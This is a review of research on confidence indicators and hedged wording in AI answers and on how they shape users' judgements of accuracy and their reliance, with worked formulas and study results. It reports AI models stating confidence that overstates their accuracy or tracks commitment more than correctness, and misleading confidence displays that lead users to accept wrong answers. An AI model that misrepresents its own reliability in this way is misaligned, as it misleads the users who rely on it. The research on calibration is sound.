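# Confidence indicators and hedged wording on AI answers: effects on users' judgement of accuracy and on their reliance

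## What confidence cues are and where the displayed confidence comes from

A confidence cue is anything an interface shows with an AI system's answer to tell the user how likely that answer is to be right. It may be a percentage, a label, shading on particular words, or a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to generate text from very large collections of it. They write just as fluently when the content is false, so the prose gives readers little help in spotting errors, and designers add confidence cues to help them. Researchers test the cues against two outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether users become better at judging when the AI is right, or at least feel that they do, and whether users stop following its wrong answers.

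Suppose someone asks a chatbot how soon the symptoms of listeriosis, a serious infection from contaminated food, appear. An interface could present the same answer in five ways:

- plain: "Symptoms usually start within two weeks."
- with a percentage: the same sentence, and beneath it "Confidence: 62%"
- with a label: the same sentence, and beside it a tag that reads "Low confidence"
- with shading: the same sentence, with a red background behind "two weeks"
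- with a hedge: "I'm not sure, but symptoms usually start within two weeks."

The medical claim is identical each time. The percentage, the label and the shading are visual indicators, which are cues outside the wording of the answer. "I'm not sure, but" is a verbal uncertainty cue, or hedge, because it expresses doubt within the sentence. A label hides the number behind it and depends on a cut-off a designer chose (62% could equally count as "medium"). Unlike a single percentage, shading shows which part of the answer is doubtful.

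For a long time, AI answers normally came without any wording about confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) put multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023 and sorted the replies into those with "weakeners" such as "I'm not sure, maybe", those with "strengtheners" such as "I'm 100% certain", and plain statements. When the models weren't asked to use such wording, only 5% of replies contained a weakener or a strengthener.

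### Three sources of confidence

The confidence shown in a cue usually comes from the probabilities with which the model generated its words, an estimate that the model writes on request, or the agreement among several answers to the same question.

**Token probabilities.** A language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. These probabilities sum to one, and software usually stores them as logarithms. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) converts a log probability *l* back to a probability with the formula e^*l*, and names OpenAI and DeepSeek as companies that let programmers read the values.

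To shade whole words, an interface must first combine their pieces. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, an experiment with medical questions, removed the punctuation, averaged the log probabilities of the pieces within each word, and then computed:

uncertainty of the word = 1 − exp(average log probability)

Their example is the word "uncertainty", which a model may split into "un", "certain" and "ty". If the three pieces had probabilities of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.99, their natural logarithms would be −0.105, −0.511 and −0.010, which average −0.209. Since exp(−0.209) is 0.81, the word's uncertainty would be 1 − 0.81 = 0.19.

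Averaging keeps long words from looking doubtful just because they have more pieces, but it also lets two confident pieces dilute a doubtful one. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025), which uses a different measure of uncertainty, takes the most uncertain piece of a word instead. With the numbers above, that rule would give 0.40 and turn the same word a much darker red. Colour schemes also vary. The auditing tool in *LLM-FACETS* (2026) colours tokens in five tiers, with dark green from a probability of 0.8 upwards and light green from 0.6, so the doubtful piece "certain" would appear in light green under the heading "high".

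A deeper problem is that a token probability measures how strongly the model favoured one continuation over others, which may mean the same thing. In a reasoning example from *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026), one word had a low probability partly because "After" (0.222) and "Now" (0.173) would have worked as well. In the listeriosis answer, "usually" might be shaded because "typically" also fits, while the number of weeks stays white.

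The easiest way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask the model. Villavicencio and colleagues prompted gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to attach a figure from 0% to 100% to its response, and showed the result as a bar with a red segment that grows with the uncertainty. For another display, the model split its response into a central claim and arguments for or against it, with a figure for each, which users saw as a diagram of connected boxes. A stated estimate doesn't require access to the model's internals, so it is the only measure available for many commercial systems. But the model generates the figure as text, and nothing in that process guarantees that it is accurate. Villavicencio and colleagues acknowledge that current methods often remain overconfident when the answer is wrong.

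Their experiment kept the text of the answers fixed but used different sources of confidence for different displays. The bar and the diagram used stated estimates, while the shading used token probabilities. They argue that each level of detail needs its own method, and they checked the material by hand for glaring conflicts. Even so, when two displays in a study like this lead to different behaviour, part of the difference may come from the numbers rather than the design.

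Hedges can come from the model in the same way. When Zhou and colleagues asked their models to express how certain they were, the confidently worded replies were right 53% of the time and the hedged ones 32%. Blind guessing would have scored 25%. The wording therefore carried some information about accuracy, but almost half of the confident-sounding replies were wrong.

**Agreement among repeated answers.** Language models usually pick their tokens with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. If ten runs of the listeriosis question give two weeks seven times, three days twice and two months once, the simplest score is the share of the most common answer, 70%. Entropy takes the shares of all the answers into account. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (2025) writes it as −Σ *p* log *p*, summed over the sampled answers, where *p* is the probability of each. Using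 the shares as probabilities gives the ten runs an entropy of 0.80. Ten identical answers would have an entropy of 0, and ten different ones 2.30. The method requires several runs for each question, and it fails when errors repeat, because a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times still scores 100% agreement.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores from any source can be judged on two separate properties, model calibration and discrimination. Model calibration is how closely the confidence a system states matches how often it is right at that level. In a well-calibrated system, about 80 of every 100 answers marked "80%" are right. Discrimination is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

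The common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one groups the answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps with each group weighted by its share of the answers. Here are ten answers from an imaginary system, six of them right:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
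|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 20 points | 8 points |
| 70% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 5 points | 2 points |
| 40% | 2 | 0 | 0% | 40 points | 8 points |

The expected calibration error is 8 + 2 + 8 = 18 percentage points, which is poor.

Another system could give the same ten answers and show "60%" beside every one. Because six of the ten are right, its calibration error would be zero, but its scores would not help users tell which four are wrong. The badly calibrated system's scores are more useful for this, because it gave its lowest score to two of the wrong answers.

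A second statistic, the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), measures this difference. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The system in the table scores 0.75, and the one that always prints "60%" scores 0.5.

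Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. Li and Steyvers (2025) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that engineers can often rescale a model's scores after training to fit its record, whereas better discrimination typically requires changes to the model's architecture or training. They also calculated how much discrimination helps a person who can choose between their own answer and the AI's. Their formula assumes that the person knows exactly how reliable they are and always switches to the AI at the best point. Under these assumptions, a less accurate AI can help more than a more accurate one if its scores make it easier to tell when to ignore it. For example, the formula predicts that a person who is right 60% of the time will reach 76% accuracy with an AI that is right 65% of the time and has an AUC of 0.86, but only 71% with an AI that is right 70% of the time and has an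 AUC of 0.64.

That advantage disappears when users can only guess, because they then do best to follow the AI whatever the confidence score. A cue can improve decisions only if the user has another source of answers, such as their own knowledge or a search engine.

### What a model's stated confidence predicts

Both statistics treat confidence as an estimate of correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether a model's stated confidence is such an estimate. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence, with no indication of the next step. Each model then saw its own answer again and had to either commit to it as the answer for a fictitious user or replace it with "I don't know". Kumaran compared how well the earlier rating predicted this choice with how well it predicted whether the answer was correct.

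Stated confidence predicted whether a model would commit to an answer or abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the AUC was higher for committing or abstaining than for correctness by 0.16 on average. Confidence from token probabilities showed no such gap. In the four models that answered without a written chain of reasoning, token probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with AUCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.51 to 0.68. On one question set, one model gave a confidence of 100 more than 98% of the time.

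The gap could arise even if confidence is just a noisy estimate of correctness, because a model that abstains whenever its confidence falls below some threshold will have confidence that predicts abstaining very well. To test this, Kumaran removed from the ratings what they shared with token probabilities. The remainder still predicted the later choice in those four models (a median AUC of 0.64 for ratings on a scale of labels) but no longer predicted correctness (0.49). So the ratings contain something related to the model's tendency to keep an answer, whether or not the answer is correct.

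This argument treats token probabilities as a proxy for the evidence behind an answer, but they are a weaker proxy in models that reason at length before answering. In those models, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did in four of the seven comparisons Kumaran could make, so designers cannot simply substitute one source for the other. Stated confidence did carry some information about correctness, though less than a percentage on a screen suggests.

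Leading models differ widely in how often they answer rather than abstain when they lack a fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a large set of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

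These percentages are shares of the questions a model did not get right, not of all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right, so its 11% applies to the other 42%, which makes about five wrong answers per hundred questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67, which is roughly right answers minus wrong ones. That implies about twelve wrong answers per hundred questions, more than Gemini's five and more than half of the questions Claude did not get right.

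The rates can also change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a drop from 92% to 51% on an older set of questions when GPT-6 Astra arrived. Users need no further warning when a model declines to answer, but when it answers wrongly, any warning has to come from a confidence cue or their own checking.

### The standard experiment

Researchers mostly study how confidence cues affect people through judge-advisor experiments. The AI, as advisor, gives advice, and the participant, as judge, sees it and gives a final answer. Researchers randomly assign participants to see different cues or none, then compare their answers.

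The study by Villavicencio and colleagues is typical. Its 192 participants each answered eight medical questions that most laypeople could not answer unaided. One group saw plain AI responses, and the other groups saw responses with the bar, the diagram or the shaded words. The researchers had prepared all the responses in advance, four right and four wrong, so that everyone read the same text. Participants could follow links or search the web before answering, which let the researchers record independent verification, meaning whether people checked an AI answer against a source other than the AI.

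Participants in this version give only a final answer. If it matches the AI's, researchers can't tell whether the AI persuaded the participant or the participant would have chosen it anyway, so only a comparison between groups shows what the cue changed. In other experiments, participants answer once before they see the advice, so researchers can see whether each person switches, much as in the choice that Li and Steyvers model. But people who have just committed to an answer may defend it more stubbornly than a chatbot user who starts with no opinion. These versions also need somewhat different measures of judgement and reliance.

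Zhou and colleagues showed participants a hard question about a country's capital and only the opening of the AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", without the final answer. Participants chose between relying on the reply and looking the answer up later. Because only the wording could guide them, the design isolates the effect of a hedge, but real users are never in this situation.

The AI in these experiments is wrong far more often than a good chatbot is on everyday questions. Villavicencio and colleagues made half of the AI's responses wrong, and so did Zhou and colleagues in the rounds where participants played for points. Researchers need many errors to test whether people reject them, but participants who see this many may watch the cues more closely than people whose chatbot is usually right.

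## How judging an AI's accuracy and acting on its answers are measured

Researchers can test a confidence cue by asking participants whether they feel able to tell when the AI is right, asking how confident they are in each answer, or recording what they do with the answers. These measures can give different results. For example, a percentage beside every answer might make users feel better able to judge accuracy even though they still accept the same errors.

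### What users report

Perceived calibration is a user's belief that they can tell when an AI is right. Researchers measure it by asking participants to rate statements such as "I can tell when this AI is right" from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They don't need to know whether any of the AI's answers are correct.

In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) asked 342 AI users in South Korea to each think of one AI system they had used and rate statements about it. Three statements measured "trust calibration", by which Rehman means people's own judgement that their trust matches the system's performance and that they know when to trust it. Rehman did not record what kind of system each person had in mind and had no data on how often it was right.

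Participants who trusted their system more also rated their calibration higher (a correlation of 0.63), and those who rated their calibration higher said they relied on the system more (0.60). People may assess a system, learn when to trust it and then rely on it. Rehman acknowledges that a simpler explanation is also possible, in which people who trust a system feel confident in that trust even when it is excessive. Only a test of the system's accuracy could distinguish between these explanations.

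Researchers can test how well participants judge accuracy by asking them to rate how likely each answer is to be right, say from 0 to 100, and comparing the ratings with the truth. They can summarize the results with the calibration error and the AUC, as they do for a model's confidence. Someone who gives right answers an average of 80 and wrong ones an average of 78 can hardly tell them apart, even if they strongly agree that they can.

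When the AI displays its confidence, though, people's ratings may drift towards it. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 participants made 40 income predictions alone, 40 with an AI that showed its confidence, and 40 more alone. Their confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's, and the effect persisted when they worked alone again. If ratings of an AI's answers shift in the same way, users who copy a well-calibrated score will look well calibrated without having judged the answers themselves.

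### Agreement with right and wrong answers

The simplest measure of behaviour is the agreement fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as follows:

agreement fraction = decisions that match the AI's ÷ all decisions

This figure mixes sensible agreement with overreliance, so researchers split it by whether the AI was right:

*H* = right AI answers accepted ÷ all right AI answers

*F* = wrong AI answers accepted ÷ all wrong AI answers

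*F* is the rate of overreliance, and 1 − *H* is the rate of underreliance. Appropriate reliance requires a high *H* and a low *F*, so a study needs both figures to show it. A cue that led people to reject every answer would reduce *F* to zero, but it would also reduce *H* to zero. Many studies report only one of these rates. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance and found that 13 reported overreliance as a separate measure but only 8 reported underreliance.

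Neither rate shows whether the AI changed anyone's answer, so 20 of the 22 reviewed studies also recorded participants' first answers before they saw the advice. With two possible answers, there are eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer.

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted all eight. In their experiment, 223 dermatologists rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant". They then saw an AI's rating and could revise their own. The researchers set the AI to be wrong on 5 of the images.

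| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 543 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 139 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 487 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 |
| Right | Right | Right | 2,847 |

The AI was wrong in 1,115 cases, and the dermatologist's final answer was also wrong in 625 of them (56%). In 543 of those, the dermatologist had already been wrong before seeing any advice. Wrong advice turned a right answer into a wrong one in only the other 82, so the 56% figure overstates overreliance.

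### Switching after advice

To isolate the AI's influence, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios that leave out the cases where the first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

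For the dermatologists, relative AI reliance was 139 ÷ (139 + 1,245) = 10.0%, and relative self-reliance was 487 ÷ (487 + 82) = 85.6%. They rarely took any advice, giving up 14% of their right answers after wrong advice and only 10% of their wrong answers after right advice. Their high self-reliance therefore may not mean that they were good at spotting bad advice. The comparison is rough because Küper and colleagues counted every slider position from 41 to 60 as wrong, so a small move could change how an answer counted.

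An older measure, the switch fraction, divides all switches to the AI's answer by all initial disagreements. Here it would be about 11%, but it doesn't distinguish good switches from bad ones.

For answers on a numerical scale, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A dermatologist who starts at 70, sees the AI's 83 and moves to 76.5 has moved halfway, so the weight of advice is 0.5. By this measure, the dermatologists relied slightly more on right advice than on wrong advice, although counting switches gave the opposite result. The weight of advice also counts small moves and cases where the first answer was already on the same side as the AI's, so two reasonable measures from one experiment can disagree about the direction of an effect.

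### Signal detection

People who seldom take good advice may be unable to recognise it, or they may be reluctant to change their minds. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to people who have to catch an AI's errors.

The theory assumes that each AI answer strikes the user as more or less credible and that the user accepts it if it seems credible enough. Right answers seem more credible on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written *d′* and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the user's threshold for accepting an answer:

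*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −[z(*H*) + z(*F*)] ÷ 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. A *d′* of 0 means the user accepts right and wrong answers equally often. A negative *c* means the user leans towards accepting answers whatever their quality, and a positive *c* means they lean towards rejecting them. The formulas assume credibility follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong answers.

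Short experiments can produce proportions of 0 or 1, for which z is infinite. The medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues had only four right answers, and a participant who accepted all four would have an *H* of 1. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of how well people recognise AI teammates, adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, which would turn 4 out of 4 into 4.5 ÷ 5 = 0.9.

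Values of *d′* from different studies are often not comparable, because researchers define *H* and *F* differently. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) includes only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. It combines ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes. In these cases, people adopted right advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time. Those rates correspond to a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take any.

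Whether reluctance to take an AI's advice does harm depends on whether the person or the AI is more accurate. In Berger and colleagues' model, a neutral criterion for accepting advice is best when the two are about equally accurate, and a more accepting one is better when the AI is more accurate. The AI in their datasets was right 77% of the time and was on average more accurate than people working alone, so people would have done better to take more of its advice.

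### An invented example

In an invented example, two groups answer yes-or-no questions with help from the same AI, and only one group sees a confidence cue. On a seven-point scale, average agreement with "I can tell when this AI is right" is 4 without the cue and 5 with it.

| | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (*H*) | 80% | 88% |
| Wrong answers accepted (*F*) | 50% | 62% |
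| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Criterion (*c*) | −0.42 | −0.74 |
| Final accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time | 65% | 63% |
| Final accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | 74% | 78% |

Without the cue, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.50) is 0, so *d′* is 0.84 and *c* is −0.42. With the cue, z(0.88) is 1.175 and z(0.62) is 0.305, so *d′* is 0.87 and *c* is −0.74. Users feel better able to judge the AI, but they have mainly become more willing to say yes, and their ability to separate right answers from wrong ones has hardly changed.

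Final accuracy combines the right answers that users accept with the wrong ones they reject. Without the cue, users accept 80% of right answers and reject 50% of wrong ones, and with it they accept 88% and reject 38%. If the AI is right half the time, the cue lowers final accuracy from 65% (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50%) to 63% (0.5 × 88% + 0.5 × 38%). If the AI is right 80% of the time, the same behaviour raises it from 74% (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50%) to 78% (0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 38%).

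The cue therefore lowers accuracy in one case and raises it in the other, though users respond to it the same way in both. It has no net effect when the AI is right 60% of the time. Above that rate, users accept more extra right answers than extra wrong ones. Almost none of the gain to 78% comes from better judgement, since users who accepted every answer without reading the cue would score 80%.

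Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a similar pattern in a real experiment with 290 participants, who looked at sets of 16 words and decided whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, and others could explore the evidence and its uncertainty without a recommendation. Accuracy and *d′* did not differ significantly between the groups. But *c* was lower in all three groups that saw recommendations, so they needed less evidence to say a theme was present. The group that could explore the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from people working alone.

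The largest shift in *c*, −0.34, was in the group that saw an explanation and uncertainty cues with the recommendation. The shift was −0.19 in the group that saw only the recommendation. Because the explanation and the cues appeared together, their effects cannot be separated. In this experiment, *H* refers to detecting a theme that is present, not accepting a correct AI answer, so the shifts in *c* are evidence about people's threshold in the task itself. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher *d′*, but their knowledge made no difference to *c*.

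### Why agreement, trust and accuracy mislead on their own

In the invented example, raw agreement rises from 65% to 75% when the AI is right half the time. That increase alone is not evidence of success or failure, because people who differ in how well they tell right answers from wrong ones can have the same agreement rate. A person could reach 65% agreement by accepting 65% of both right and wrong answers (*d′* = 0), or by accepting 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones (*d′* = 1.53).

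Trust scales have a different weakness, in that people's reports only loosely match their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance had a correlation of 0.43 with how often they followed the AI's advice, which means it accounted for about 18% of the variation. Among the dermatologists, trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in the weight of advice. Those who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its advice whether it was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, that looks more like a difference in willingness to accept advice (*c*) than in ability to tell right advice from wrong (*d′*), so a cue that raises trust may only lower the threshold for accepting advice.

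Satisfaction is also an unreliable guide to how accurately people decide. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, cite an experiment in which people found searching with a language model more satisfying even when their decisions were less accurate. They recommend measuring doubt, checking and reliance separately. Measuring checking also helps in interpreting *d′*. If participants can search the web, a high *d′* may mean that they looked up the doubtful answers, and researchers need a record of their searches to tell whether the cue prompted them to.

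Final accuracy is the most common measure, reported in 16 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and it is what users ultimately care about. But it depends on how often the AI in the experiment is right, so a cue that looks harmful with an AI that is wrong half the time could look helpful with a more accurate one. Final accuracy also doesn't show how people arrived at it. The dermatologists' accuracy rose by only one percentage point, from 64% to 65%, because they gained 142 right answers but lost 88.

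A score for appropriate reliance can mislead if it adds up accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant. The effect of explanations on how often participants followed the AI also did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper therefore warns against reading the higher score as a better ability to tell right advice from wrong.

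### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

Under all these measures, accepting an answer that turns out to be wrong counts as a mistake. But if an answer has a 90% chance of being right and the user has no better information, accepting it is sensible, even though the user will appear to have overrelied one time in ten. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and makes the best possible use of it.

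Their framework starts from cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's. The reliance level is the share of these cases in which the person follows the AI. Overreliance then means following the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, not accepting a particular wrong answer. To find out what people lose and why, Guo and colleagues compare their actual score with three others:

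- The rational baseline is the score from always following the AI or always keeping one's own answer, whichever is better.
- The rational benchmark is the score of the ideal decision-maker, who chooses between the two answers case by case.
- The mis-reliant benchmark is the best score available to someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the participants did, but picks the right occasions.

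The gap between the rational benchmark and the rational baseline, written Δ, is the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case. Guo and colleagues express two kinds of loss as shares of it:

reliance loss = (rational benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) ÷ Δ

discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − actual score) ÷ Δ

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong occasions.

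In another invented case, users and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI labels 50 of its answers "high confidence" and is right on 45 of them. It labels the other 50 "low confidence" and is right on 15. Always following the AI would give 60 right answers, which is the rational baseline. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI when the label is "high" and keeps the human answer when it is "low", and so gets 45 + 35 = 80 right.

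The actual users follow the AI 60 times, on 40 of the "high" answers and 20 of the "low" ones, and on average get 64 right. If they had still followed it 60 times, but on all 50 "high" answers and only 10 "low" ones, they would have got 76 right. Their reliance loss is (80 − 76) ÷ 20 = 20%, and their discrimination loss is (76 − 64) ÷ 20 = 60%. These users follow the AI too often, but they would gain far more by using the label to decide which answers to follow than by just following fewer.

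Guo and colleagues found much the same when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from the American law school admission test. Explanations of the AI's advice had not improved participants' results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance. Participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this caused very little of their loss, most of which came from following it on the wrong questions.

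The baseline can also show that an experiment leaves little room for human judgement. In a study of fake hotel reviews that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by overruling it. Similarly, the dermatologists finished at 65% but would have scored 79% by copying the AI every time, because it was right on 19 of the 24 images.

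The rational benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, as with written questions, because researchers never see the same case often enough to learn how reliable each answer was. Guo and colleagues mainly used an upper estimate, which can exaggerate how much people could have gained, though they report reaching the same conclusions with a more cautious method. The framework also requires people to have their own answer to compare with the AI's, and many chatbot users don't have one.

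## What happens when the displayed confidence is accurate or misleading

The argument for showing confidence has three premises: the display tracks accuracy, users understand it, and users act on it. If the display doesn't track accuracy, understanding it and acting on it does harm, because it leads users to accept wrong answers and reject right ones. To measure this harm, researchers have scripted an AI's confidence to be accurate, too high, too low, or higher for wrong answers than for right ones, and recorded what people do.

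### Labels that point the right or the wrong way

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice with a note that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident. They could then change their answer. By design, the AI was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. People working alone in a pilot study had solved about 26%, so the AI was nearly twice as accurate as they were.

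On eight puzzles, the confidence label matched the correctness of the advice: the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. On seven the label was misleading, and on the other five it read "medium". Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between first and final answers when the label matched, and by only 2 points when it didn't. Appropriate reliance was measured as the share of cases in which participants corrected an error after good advice, ended up right despite bad advice, or agreed with the AI and adjusted their own confidence in the right direction. It was 0.47 when the label matched and 0.25 when it didn't.

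Two further measures show where the difference came from:

automation bias = right first answers abandoned after wrong advice ÷ right first answers kept after wrong advice

conservatism bias = wrong first answers left uncorrected after right advice ÷ wrong first answers corrected after right advice

Automation bias was 0.14 with matching labels and 0.46 with contradictory ones. Both values are below 1, so most participants who started with the right answer kept it, even when a "highly confident" AI disagreed. Conservatism bias was 0.54 with matching labels and 6.29 with contradictory ones, so when the AI gave right advice with a "low" label, about six wrong answers stayed wrong for every one that participants corrected. Converted to approximate percentages, the four values are:

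| Advice | Label | Match? | Bias value | What participants did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | High | Yes | 0.54 | Corrected 65% of their wrong answers |
| Right | Low | No | 6.29 | Corrected 14% of their wrong answers |
| Wrong | High | No | 0.46 | Abandoned 32% of their right answers |
| Wrong | Low | Yes | 0.14 | Abandoned 12% of their right answers |

These percentages roughly reproduce the main result. Suppose people start at 26% and half of the advice in each set is correct. With matching labels, they would gain about 22 points, nearly all from accepting correct advice labelled "high". With contradictory labels, the gains and losses would almost cancel out, leaving a gain of about 1 point.

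The table also shows that "calibrated" has an unusual meaning in this experiment. Calibration describes a set of answers, not a single one. A system that is right on 30% of its low-confidence answers may be perfectly calibrated, and those right answers contribute to its calibration. Fregosi and colleagues compared labels that always showed high confidence on correct answers and low confidence on wrong ones with labels that always did the reverse, which is an extreme difference in discrimination.

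As Fregosi and colleagues define it, wrong advice has a matching label when it is labelled "low", so their comparison of biases under matching and misleading labels is a comparison of "low" and "high" labels. This is why the figures for all high-confidence and all low-confidence advice are almost the same as those in the table. Participants followed "high" more than "low" whether or not the AI was right, and nothing suggests that they noticed when a label was misleading. Fregosi and colleagues propose that people may have sensed the mismatch, because they rated advice with matching labels as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). But a slightly different mix of labels in the two sets could explain that gap, since ratings differed much more between "high" (2.48) and "low" (1.87).

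Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, with the same label on each, so the puzzles may account for part of the effect. Participants abandoned fewer right answers after wrong advice labelled "medium" (about 7%) than after wrong advice labelled "low" (12%), the reverse of what the labels should produce, although the margins of error overlap. The first three puzzles also never had wrong advice or a contradictory label, so the matching set benefited from participants' first impressions. Fregosi and colleagues recommend a random order for future studies. The gap between 20 points and 2 is probably too wide for order alone to explain, but its exact size is specific to these puzzles.

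### Confidence that is uniformly too high or too low

Real systems more often overstate their confidence on all answers than show high confidence when wrong and low confidence when right. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of error with photographs from three American cities. Participants guessed the city, saw the AI's choice and its confidence as a percentage, and could then change their guess. The AI was right 70% of the time for every group, but its average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People working alone were right about 65% of the time.

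In the first experiment, 126 participants got no information about how accurate the AI's displayed confidence was. In the second, another 126 learned at the start whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and got feedback on their answers to ten practice photos. Both groups then judged 30 photos without feedback.

| Information about the display | Average confidence shown | Participants who described the display correctly | Rate of adopting the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy |
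|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 29% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| None | 70% | 76% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| None | 80% | 26% | 70% | 7.2 points |
| Warning and practice | 60% | 76% | 45% | 7.0 points |
| Warning and practice | 70% | 71% | 59% | 12.5 points |
| Warning and practice | 80% | 74% | 46% | 8.0 points |

Without help, most participants assumed the displayed confidence was well calibrated, whatever it showed, and shifting it by only ten points in either direction lowered their accuracy by about five points. The overconfident AI raised overreliance from 28% to 41%, and the underconfident one raised underreliance from 73% to 83%. Taken literally, though, these rates mean that people with the well-calibrated display took 27% of right advice and 28% of wrong advice, which is inconsistent with adopting the AI's advice 57% of the time. The differences between groups are therefore better evidence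 than the rates themselves.

With the warning, about three quarters of participants recognised the mismatch. The warning also cut overreliance on the overconfident AI from 41% to 32%, but underreliance on it rose from 73% to 80%, and accuracy did not improve significantly. Participants had reason to distrust the percentages, but they also trusted the AI's predictions less, even though these were as accurate as before. Trust in the predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale.

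The wording of the warning may have contributed. Its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, which is twice the real gap of 10 points. Someone who subtracted 20 points from a displayed 80% would get 60%, less than the 65% accuracy that people achieved alone, and could sensibly ignore the AI. This can't be the whole explanation, because participants with the underconfident AI read the opposite example and still rejected about as much correct advice as before. Telling people that a display is wrong seems to make them warier of the whole system. To correct the numbers, they would also need to know how far off the numbers are.

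### When exaggerated confidence helps

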